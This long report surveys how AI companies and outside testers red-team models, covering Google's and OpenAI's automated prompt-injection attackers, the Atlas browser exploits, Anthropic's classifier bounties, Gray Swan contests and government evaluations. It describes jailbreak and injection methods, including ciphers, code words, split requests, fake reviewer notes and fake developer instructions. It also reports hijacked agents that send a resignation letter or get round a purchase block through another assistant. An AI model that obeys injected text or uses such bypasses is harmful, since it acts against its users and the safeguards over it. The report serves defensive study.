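Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) argues for several layers of defence. The layers should preferably fail in different ways. For example, a classifier that never reads the attacker's email is harder to mislead than a second model that reads the same email as the first model does.

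Some defences go further and have the assistant plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so an email cannot add a command to the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these defences out because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They warn that this approach suits only some tasks. An assistant cannot plan every step in advance if the user asks it to do whatever an email requests.

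### From a new attack to a fix

By April 2026 Google had connected its attack programs to a wider process for fixing Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs. Gavish describes a central catalogue of new attacks from human and automated red teams, outside researchers and public reports. A tool called Simula generates variants of each attack. Google uses these variants to retrain its filters and Gemini, and to improve the instructions it gives its models.

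Google then simulates attacks on Workspace with and without each change. These simulations resemble a production system more closely than the 2025 tests of the model alone, because they include the applications around Gemini. Gavish publishes no success rates from them.

In urgent cases, Google can change hard-coded rules without retraining a model. It might block a pattern of text, remove suspicious links, require the user to confirm an action, or forbid certain combinations of tools. Gavish says these "point fixes" are faster than updating a model, but doesn't say how long they take. Restricting which tools Gemini can use together should stay effective longer than blocking a pattern, because an attacker can evade a blocked pattern by rewording.

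Google's other claims about speed are similarly hard to assess. Gavish reports that the new process increased the generation of synthetic data by 75%, but more data does not necessarily lead to earlier repairs. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Google accelerated its work on mitigating cyber risks after Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold, but does not say by how many days. Even with constant automated attacks, a weakness that requires retraining could remain until the next version of Gemini.

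Tests by outsiders suggest that later versions still need such repairs. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) used a program to develop prompt injections against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then tested them on other models. The injections succeeded 60.0% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 40.4% on GPT-5.2 and 35.9% on GPT-5.4. These rates are not comparable with Google's because the tasks and attacks differ. But they show that an attacker can prepare an injection on another company's model, in which case Google would find no failed attempts in its logs.

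## OpenAI's trained attacker against the Atlas browser agent

Google DeepMind used attack programs to try to make Gemini issue one unwanted command, while OpenAI has looked for longer attacks, in which an agent carries out a whole harmful task. OpenAI's target was the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser it launched on 21 October 2025. In agent mode, ChatGPT views web pages, clicks and types in the user's browser, with access to any accounts the user is logged in to.

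Two months after Atlas launched, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated attacker that keeps searching for prompt injections against the browser agent. The attacker is a language model, and OpenAI trains it on the results of its attacks. This is close to a continuous exercise, except that the attacks run in a simulator. OpenAI mentions no defenders trying to detect the attacks, so the attacks yield no detection times. That gap mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI was slow to notice an attack by its own agents.

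### How the attacker learns

Each attack goes through the following steps:

1. The attacker writes a candidate injection aimed at a harmful task, such as sending an email or moving money.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injection.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker revises the injection and runs the simulation again, several times if necessary, before it settles on a final version.
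5. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker if the attack succeeds, which makes it more likely to use similar methods next time.

The simulator helps the attacker improve its current injection. The reward updates the attacker's parameters, so it proposes better injections at the start of the next search.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the harmful tasks are long. The attacker may have to steer the agent through dozens or hundreds of steps, and the outcome is known only at the end. Shi and colleagues could score a trigger by the probability Gemini assigned to one malicious command, but a long task has no single command to score. Reinforcement learning needs only the final result. It makes everything the attacker wrote in a successful attempt somewhat more likely, without anyone having to identify which sentences made it succeed.

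A hypothetical example shows why this takes many attempts. If an attack has 30 steps and the agent stays on the attacker's path at each step with probability 90%, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so about 96 of every 100 attempts earn no reward. If training raises the probability at each step to 95%, the attack succeeds about 21% of the time. Small improvements at each step therefore make the whole attack much more likely to succeed, but the attacker needs many attempts to find them. OpenAI has the computing power to run these attempts. It also expects the attacker to improve as the underlying language models do.

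The attacker learns more from each attempt because it can read a record of the agent's reasoning. After a failed attack, for example, the record might show that the agent read the malicious email at step 12 but dismissed it because the sender was unknown, and the attacker can then work on that problem. OpenAI does not show this reasoning to outside users, who would see only that the agent had ignored the email. OpenAI hopes this advantage will help its attacker find weaknesses before outsiders do.

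OpenAI has not published a comparison of the Atlas attacker with and without access to the reasoning. The closest evidence comes from its later paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which gave an attacking model a fixed number of queries to a target. The attacker succeeded more often when it could refine one attack across queries than when it made independent attempts, and the advantage was clearest with many queries. Besides the reasoning, the feedback included scores from other models and the probabilities of the target's words, so the experiment does not show how much the reasoning alone helped.

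### A resignation letter in place of an out-of-office reply

In one finding that OpenAI uses to illustrate the process, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

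At Microsoft, the red team would pass such a finding to a product team. OpenAI describes a more direct process, in which it immediately starts training against a new kind of successful attack. It trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, concentrating on attacks that currently succeed, so that the agent learns to ignore the planted instructions and finish the user's task. By the time OpenAI published its account on 22 December, it had released a retrained model to all Atlas users.

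Engineers can also use the records of successful attacks to improve the protections around the model. The records might show that monitoring should have raised an alarm, or that the agent's standing safety instructions were unclear. OpenAI strengthened these protections in the same update but does not say which changes came from the resignation attack. Its agents are already meant to ask for confirmation before sending an email, and OpenAI does not explain why that check failed to stop the letter. According to Dataconomy (2025), the updated agent recognised the injection while scanning the inbox and warned the user.

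Attacks by outsiders can enter the same process. OpenAI looks for signs of attacks across its services, has its own attacker imitate the methods it observes, and uses the results to improve its defences. Peng and colleagues similarly generated variants of an observed jailbreak. Wallace and colleagues found that they could easily steer a later attacker with a few examples or general guidance, which suggests how a team could turn a single outside report into many test cases. However, OpenAI has not described an outside attack that went through the whole process.

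### What OpenAI measured and what it claims

The resignation letter shows that the attacker can find at least one serious attack on a long task. OpenAI also claims that the attacker found strategies that its human testers had not found and outsiders had not reported. The company does not say how many, or describe them in enough detail for outsiders to check. Even if the claim is correct, criminals may have known of the same strategies without reporting them.

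The account gives no attack success rate before or after the update, whereas Google DeepMind published these rates for adaptive attacks on successive versions of Gemini. According to Tech Digest, an OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the new measures had measurably reduced successful injections. The warning about the resignation email is weak evidence that the update works, because OpenAI had used that attack to improve the agent and published no adaptive test of the update.

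OpenAI also doesn't say how long it took to find or fix the weakness, but it published its account 62 days after Atlas launched. If the weakness was present at launch and the update fixed it, users were exposed for at most 62 days. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that time went into finding the attack and how much into retraining.

### Outside demonstrations after the launch

Within hours of Atlas's launch, outsiders published demonstrations in which a few words in a Google Doc influenced the browser's behaviour, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. OpenAI had already done what its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called "extensive red-teaming", Nolan (2025) reported two days after the launch in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*. OpenAI had also trained the model to ignore malicious instructions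 and added systems to detect and block attacks.

An attacker that plants instructions in documents and emails should be able to find the Google Doc attack. Other early demonstrations used less obvious routes, and Nolan describes one that targeted the clipboard. Two security firms, LayerX and NeuralTrust, also published findings within about a week. Paz (2025) presents LayerX's in *ChatGPT Tainted Memories*, and the OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025) summarises NeuralTrust's.

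| Target | How the attack worked | Why a search for malicious page text might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Clipboard | The agent clicked a button that secretly copied a malicious link | The harm comes later, when the user pastes the link |
| ChatGPT's memory | A malicious page used the victim's login to store instructions in the memory | The instructions arrive through a forged web request, before the user asks for anything |
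| Address bar | Atlas treated text that resembled a web address as a trusted command | The text does not come from a page that the agent is reading |

In these demonstrations, several people outside OpenAI found ways to manipulate Atlas within days, without seeing the agent's reasoning. The demonstrations do not show how often the attacks would have worked on ordinary users, and OpenAI may already have known of some of the weaknesses.

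Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido doubts that more testing can solve the underlying problem. He told Nolan (2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*) that automated red teaming can catch obvious failures, but agents need clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI also doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved.

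### Limiting what a successful injection can do

By March 2026 OpenAI was putting more emphasis on such limits. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks people use on each other. In one example from outside researchers, a routine-looking email about a company restructuring told the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked in 50% of tests with one user request. OpenAI says that filters usually miss such attacks because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie.

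OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard checks for attempts to send information from a conversation to a third party. When it finds one, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. In Atlas it covers page visits and bookmarks. Like Google's limits on combining tools, Safe Url does not depend on recognising the injection. However, it is designed to prevent leaks, so it might not stop an injection that makes the agent send a resignation letter containing no private information.

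The security company Zenity tested Atlas independently and reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, Zenity's researchers asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. The linked page contained hidden instructions, which the agent followed by opening the user's WhatsApp account and messaging every contact. The message asked each recipient to sign up too, so the attack could spread. The researchers exploited filters built to catch threats in English and convinced the agent that it was working in a test environment.

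The researchers also got the agent to put a tablet in an Amazon shopping cart and add a delivery address. OpenAI's safeguards blocked it from using the purchase button, but not from asking Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. The researchers had the agent ask, and Rufus placed the order.

Zenity still considered Atlas the best protected of the tools it tested. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) lists products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity among those affected. Zenity's assessment is consistent with OpenAI's claim that its defences had improved, but Gulf News gives no date for the tests, so they may have begun before the December update.

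OpenAI told reporters that it had strengthened Atlas earlier in 2026 but gave no date, so the repair time can't be calculated. According to SecurityWeek, there is no easy patch because the attacks depend on the agent's ability to read pages and act across the user's accounts. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to close on 9 August 2026 but moved the browsing features to another product, as Bonifacic (2026) explains in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*. OpenAI says the protections moved with them, but some weaknesses may have moved too.

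### A stronger attacker trained against many defenders

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker for testing and training its models more generally. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-Red grew out of the Atlas attacker. The company had already used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its production models, starting with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), or with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues.

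GPT-Red and a group of defending models train at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward when a permitted attack succeeds, while the defenders earn one for resisting an attack and completing their original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public contest. It broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human contestants. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it could not test its attacks on the target, and much better when it could. Some of GPT-Red's advantage therefore probably comes from testing its attacks repeatedly on the target.

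OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the new model in the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. This is better evidence than the single Atlas demonstration, because GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to the new model. However, as with Gemini 2.5, the attacks in training and testing came from the same source.

GPT-Red also provides some evidence that attacks developed in simulation work on real systems. An AI agent made by Andon Labs runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy and then attacked the live agent. It got an expensive item's price cut to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were still being tested when it published the result. The simulation closely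 matched the real agent, and such a close match would be harder to achieve for a browser that can visit any website.

### Searching where real attackers are not

A trained attacker tends to repeat attacks that have worked before. In early experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against several defenders with different weaknesses produced more varied attacks. When they took attacks developed against one of nine models and tried them on the other eight, some failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to exploit weaknesses particular to each model.

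Adding more defenders does not help if the simulator leaves out the route that real attackers use. GPT-Red can change one tool response or a set of ordinary files, such as an email or part of a web page. For agents that work from screenshots, as Atlas did, it can alter a marked area such as an advertisement or a comment. These rules stop it from earning rewards with unrealistic attacks, but they would also rule out an attack like LayerX's, which used a forged request to write to ChatGPT's memory. A simulator could find Zenity's purchase attack only if it included a shopping assistant that behaves like Rufus.

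A simple calculation shows how this can distort a success rate. Let c be the share of real attacks that use routes the attacker searches:

```
real success rate = c × (success rate on searched routes)
                    + (1 − c) × (success rate on other routes)
```

As an invented example, suppose training reduces the success rate on searched routes to 0.05%, while attacks by other routes still work 30% of the time. If 90% of real attacks use the searched routes, about 3% of all attacks succeed. Attackers who notice the difference have good reason to switch to the other routes. If they all switch, 30% of attacks succeed, although the internal test still shows 0.05%.

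Wallace and colleagues checked for this problem by keeping some attacks and whole kinds of task out of GPT-5.6's training. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests, so its training generalised to some extent, but many attacks still worked. The researchers had deliberately kept some of the strongest attacks for testing, and scoring errors may account for some of the failures.

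GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection that human contestants wrote in 2025, but this was a fixed set of attacks written for earlier models. Wallace and colleagues accept that humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside testers alongside it.

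## Outside attackers in bounties, public contests and independent evaluations

Besides training attackers such as GPT-Red, companies can bring in people from outside in three main ways. In a bug bounty, a company pays people who report the kinds of weakness it has asked for. In a public contest, an organiser offers prizes for attacks on models from several companies. Independent evaluators, such as government institutes and nonprofits, test a company's systems by agreement, often for months. Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which can add outside specialists to the company's own team, does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

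The table compares Anthropic's bounties, the contests run by the security company Gray Swan, and joint testing with the American and British governments.

| | Bounty | Public contest | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The protected model, sometimes with a description of its defences | Anonymous agents with simulated tools | Unprotected models, unreleased defences and internal documents |
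| Payment | From the developer, for jailbreaks that meet its criteria | Prizes, with developers among the sponsors | Public money, in the case of government institutes |
| Duration | One week to two months at first, now open-ended | Three weeks to a month, then a new contest | Months, with weekly or even daily contact |
| Disclosure | Participants in Anthropic's current programme may not publish jailbreaks | The organisers publish overall results | The developer publishes most of the detail |
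| Who must fix the weakness | The developer that runs the bounty | Each developer whose model failed | The developer, while testing continues |

Outsiders can shorten discovery time, but they cannot repair a company's model or filters. Repair time therefore still depends on the developer.

### A bounty without a full winner

In 2024 Anthropic offered a bounty for breaking a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and about 183 actively participated. Participants sought a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly any question in a subject. Anthropic set ten questions and told participants how the defence worked. An answer counted if it had at least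 half the detail an unprotected model would give, and the reward rose with the number of qualifying answers, up to $15,000.

No participant got all ten answers in two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). Anthropic paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes. Nine of the 113 reports answered more than six questions in half detail, but none answered more than five in full detail.

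The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's reason was that a novice building a weapon would need many answers. But an attacker stuck on one step may need only one answer, and more than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question.

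The payment rules also influenced the attacks. Many of the best reports exploited the automatic grader more than the classifiers. Some participants reworded questions until they sounded harmless. Others got very long answers that matched many items on the grader's list but would have had little practical use. Participants had no financial reason to improve an answer once it reached half detail, so Sharma and colleagues accept that larger rewards might have produced stronger attacks.

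One participant's apparent universal jailbreak was actually a fault in the surrounding software, which could send up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault.

The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, since it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The result was therefore only weak evidence about any defence that Anthropic could release.

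### A public test broken on the sixth day

Anthropic then built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests. From 3 to 10 February 2025, the company let the public attack a model protected by Constitutional Classifiers, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The number of people who passed the first question was also 339, so the participant count may leave out anyone who failed it.

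Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. The most successful strategies in the test included ciphers, role-play and harmless code words, such as "water" for the nerve agent soman. On the third day, Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. These prizes may have sped up the result. Anthropic eventually paid out $55,000, all of it to the four winners.

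The public test seems to have gone much worse than the 2024 bounty, but chance could explain part of the difference. If a 4,720-hour search finds nothing, the true rate could still be as high as one success per 1,600 hours, using the usual 95% limit. The public test's rate of one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is within that limit. This calculation treats all hours as equal, although an hour from a very skilled attacker is probably worth many from a beginner.

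Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the test, so that everyone attacked the same target. In ordinary use, the company could investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the defence after a successful attack. The test therefore measured how long the classifiers could resist attacks without a blue team. Participants also had an advantage over real attackers, because the automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough, while someone making a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out.

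### From occasional bounties to a standing one

In May 2025 Anthropic invited researchers to attack an updated version of its safety defenses before release, and offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). The bounty ended on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new one for its model Claude Opus 4.

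By March 2026 the bounty had no end date, which made it close to a continuous exercise. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its current classifiers, and can earn up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak they report. One of the program's stated aims is to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects vulnerabilities. It could produce realistic detection times only if the people monitoring it treated participants' traffic like everyone else's.

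Participants in Anthropic's programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that they took part, but they need the company's permission to publish a jailbreak, even after it has been fixed. This secrecy keeps criminals from learning attacks that work, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how long repairs take. Anthropic alone decides which reports to pay for.

### Four versions of the classifiers

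The code words used in the public test exploited a weakness in Anthropic's defence, which checked messages and answers separately. Anthropic later addressed this in the redesign described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which appeared in January 2026, eleven months after the test. Anthropic may have used narrower fixes in the meantime, so this gap doesn't show how long any one jailbreak took to fix.

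Outside testers attacked four versions. In the table, a serious jailbreak got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail, and a universal jailbreak got answers to all eight. The hours are testers' working time, not the calendar time it took to find a jailbreak.

| Version | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Time needed to find them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
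| Separate checks of messages and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 27 hours on average for the four universal ones |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 100 hours for the only universal one |
| A small classifier first, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 33 hours on average, none universal |
| Final version, which also uses the model's internal calculations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 30 hours, not universal |

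The figures suggest that the redesign helped, but the evidence for the final version alone is weak. Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest version's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none if the finds were independent. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer versions combined, which had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts. However, the tests were not fully comparable, because Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some of them and the classifiers did not all protect the same model.

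Bounty participants can also miss what better-equipped attackers would find. No participant in this bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but expert testers outside it did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Some jailbreaks make a model's answers less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using a set of difficult science questions, which the model normally answered correctly 74% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. This loss of accuracy gives defenders some protection even when an attack succeeds, though the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage.

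### 1.8 million attacks on 22 models

A contest can attract more people than an invitation-only bounty and let them attack models from several companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models from eight companies, without knowing which model they were attacking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors.

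The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools and introduced new ones each week. In one scenario, a shopping assistant has information showing that its user is 14, and the attacker has to make it buy a gun. Participants could talk to an agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read. An AI judge scored each attack, and experts from the government institutes settled appeals.

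Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour. The success rate was higher when counted by session, at 12.7%, presumably because people could make several attempts in each. Hidden instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct requests in 5.7%.

The prize fund of $171,800 comes to less than $3 per successful attack, but the 62,000 successes did not each reveal a separate weakness. Some of the prize money rewarded the number of successful attacks, so participants had a reason to reuse a method wherever it worked. Other prizes, for speed and for the first success against a model, gave them more reason to look for new methods.

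Many attacks could be reused. The researchers took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. Those that broke the more resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too. Models from the same company often had similar weaknesses. One template, in which an attacker only had to change the harmful request, worked for 58% of the forbidden behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

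Other common methods included pretending that a new session had begun, imitating the model's private reasoning, and presenting the attacker's text as new instructions from the developer. A company that learns of such an attack on a competitor's model can test its own model before anyone uses the attack on it. Competitors do not get this warning from a bounty that one company runs under a non-disclosure agreement.

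The researchers found little consistent relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, so buying a more capable model would not have been a reliable defence. Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant but made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini.

### A benchmark made from the winning attacks

Gray Swan and the institute selected 4,700 successful attacks for the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. They used a stricter AI judge to remove doubtful successes, then took up to five good attacks for each combination of model and forbidden behaviour. They ran the attacks on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

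The models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all of them with ten. These rates are high partly because the researchers had selected attacks that already worked, but the attacks also worked on the two new models.

A benchmark lets a developer repeat the contest's attacks on each new version with little effort. But the test is fixed, so a model could pass by learning to recognise those 4,700 attacks. To discourage this, the researchers planned a private leaderboard with new attacks from later contests. The leaderboard would still not adapt each attack to a new defence as a human contestant would.

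### The Arena in 2026

Gray Swan has since held contests on prompt injection much more often. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists contests in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. Participants tried to make agents cause irreversible harm, such as deleting data or making an unintended payment. Even at this pace, an attack invented just after one contest closes may not be entered until the next.

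On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched Arena, the website that hosts the contests. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) describes Gray Swan's largest competition so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. New scenarios were due each week until 2 November. Reflection AI describes the targets as production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in actual products. Attacks on them should reveal more about a product's weaknesses than attacks on the simulated agents of 2025, though Gray Swan still runs its tests in isolated environments.

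The rules require a person to operate each AI agent under test. Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that does more than it should. The company also watches for agents trying to break out of the test environment.

Gray Swan's public Arena offers only models with their safeguards on. In separate private contests, vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards. The public therefore sees only part of what companies learn from Gray Swan.

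Variety among contestants may also be harder to maintain. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in the first contest, in 2024, clever contestants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. The top contestant on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking agents now takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson says fewer people are both able and willing to do it. About 15,000 people joined the Arena's online community, but Gray Swan has had to work to keep them interested, and now offers lessons, beginners' challenges and a route to paid testing work.

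### Two software flaws and a hijacked agent

Government testers get far more access than contestants. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says CAISI found two new security flaws.

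CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws in ChatGPT Agent useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent through malicious content, and the full attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. The testers used the agent itself to help find the flaws.

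OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. Developers have published few repair times for AI products. The speed is plausible because part of the attack relied on ordinary software flaws, which engineers can often patch without retraining a model. It is a poor guide to how long OpenAI would take to correct the model's tendency to follow malicious instructions. OpenAI dates the collaboration to July, the month it released the product. If CAISI found the flaws that month, users were exposed for a few weeks at most.

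### Months of attack and repair

The British institute began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI and the institute met roughly once a week. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again.

OpenAI gave the institute's testers its internal rules on biological misuse, the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and models without some of the usual safeguards. It could turn off individual protections so the testers could tell which one had stopped an attack. It also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. With these advantages, the institute could find weaknesses that an ordinary attacker would probably miss.

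The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI's engineers changed the product's configuration where harmful content could enter or leave without passing through moderation. The company also corrected how it enforced some rules and retrained classifiers on particular weaknesses. OpenAI does not say how long these changes took.

According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker. This is uncertain because the ban system was off and nobody measured how long it would have taken to act.

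Anthropic gave both institutes similar access, including several early versions of its classifiers, models with different levels of protection, and descriptions of known weaknesses. Testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, which let them improve a failed attack step by step. During important phases, the teams were in daily contact. Anthropic reports that they found, among other things:

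- A false note claiming that a person had already reviewed a message could get it past an early classifier. Anthropic patched this weakness.
- Ciphers and substituted characters could hide harmful requests. Anthropic improved its detection of disguised text.
- Testers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and spread them through a longer text. Anthropic changed its filters in response.
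- One universal jailbreak encoded a whole harmful exchange. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the underlying weakness rather than blocking that one method.

The restructuring is good evidence that expert testers can prompt more than a quick patch. Anthropic publishes no dates for it or for the other repairs. The company thinks bounties bring in many varied reports from many kinds of people, while specialist teams are better at finding complex weaknesses that require deep knowledge of a system.

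The governments' statements give outsiders little help in verifying these accounts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the companies' posts for information on the improvements. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same, but confirms that the companies shared private tools and details of their safeguards. Both companies took part voluntarily, and the claim of a one-day repair comes only from OpenAI.

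People who test without an agreement lack both this access and the legal security that comes with it. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports on a workshop where many speakers wanted legal protection for outside testers. Without that protection, a developer can largely decide which outsiders can look for weaknesses without legal risk.

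### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI agreed within days to do the same. Later that month, six companies signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) stresses that these steps are voluntary and that no uniform rules exist. It also quotes Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who says that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings.

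Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes giving embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Besides testing models, they could watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Accenture, a consulting firm, will also red-team models and test their safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity.

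Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators may see, how they should report, or who should pay them. It chose Accenture, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic already had a joint business group with the firm and will pay for its evaluation work. A firm that hopes to keep a large client has a reason to soften a harsh report. Several evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

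Nonprofits that take no payment for evaluations avoid some of this pressure. One is METR, which helped review OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. But METR accepts free use of the companies' models, and it needs their permission to see anything private.

### Control over what evaluators publish

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

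Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, which may well include Accenture, it reserves the right to approve reports at first. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information from reports but does not seek to approve the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major cuts.

Some confidentiality is reasonable, since a report on an unrepaired weakness could help attackers. But the same information may be both commercially valuable and essential to judging a risk. Evaluators who have the right to disclose that cuts were made can warn readers that something is missing, but readers still cannot check the conclusion.

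For a report dated 5 November 2026, METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data from Anthropic and interviewing employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's cuts to the report limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the cuts included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

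Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote, "We redacted a lot." He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also explained that the study began well before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it. The report is therefore evidence of what deep access can produce, but not a first result of the September promise.

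### What was in place before December

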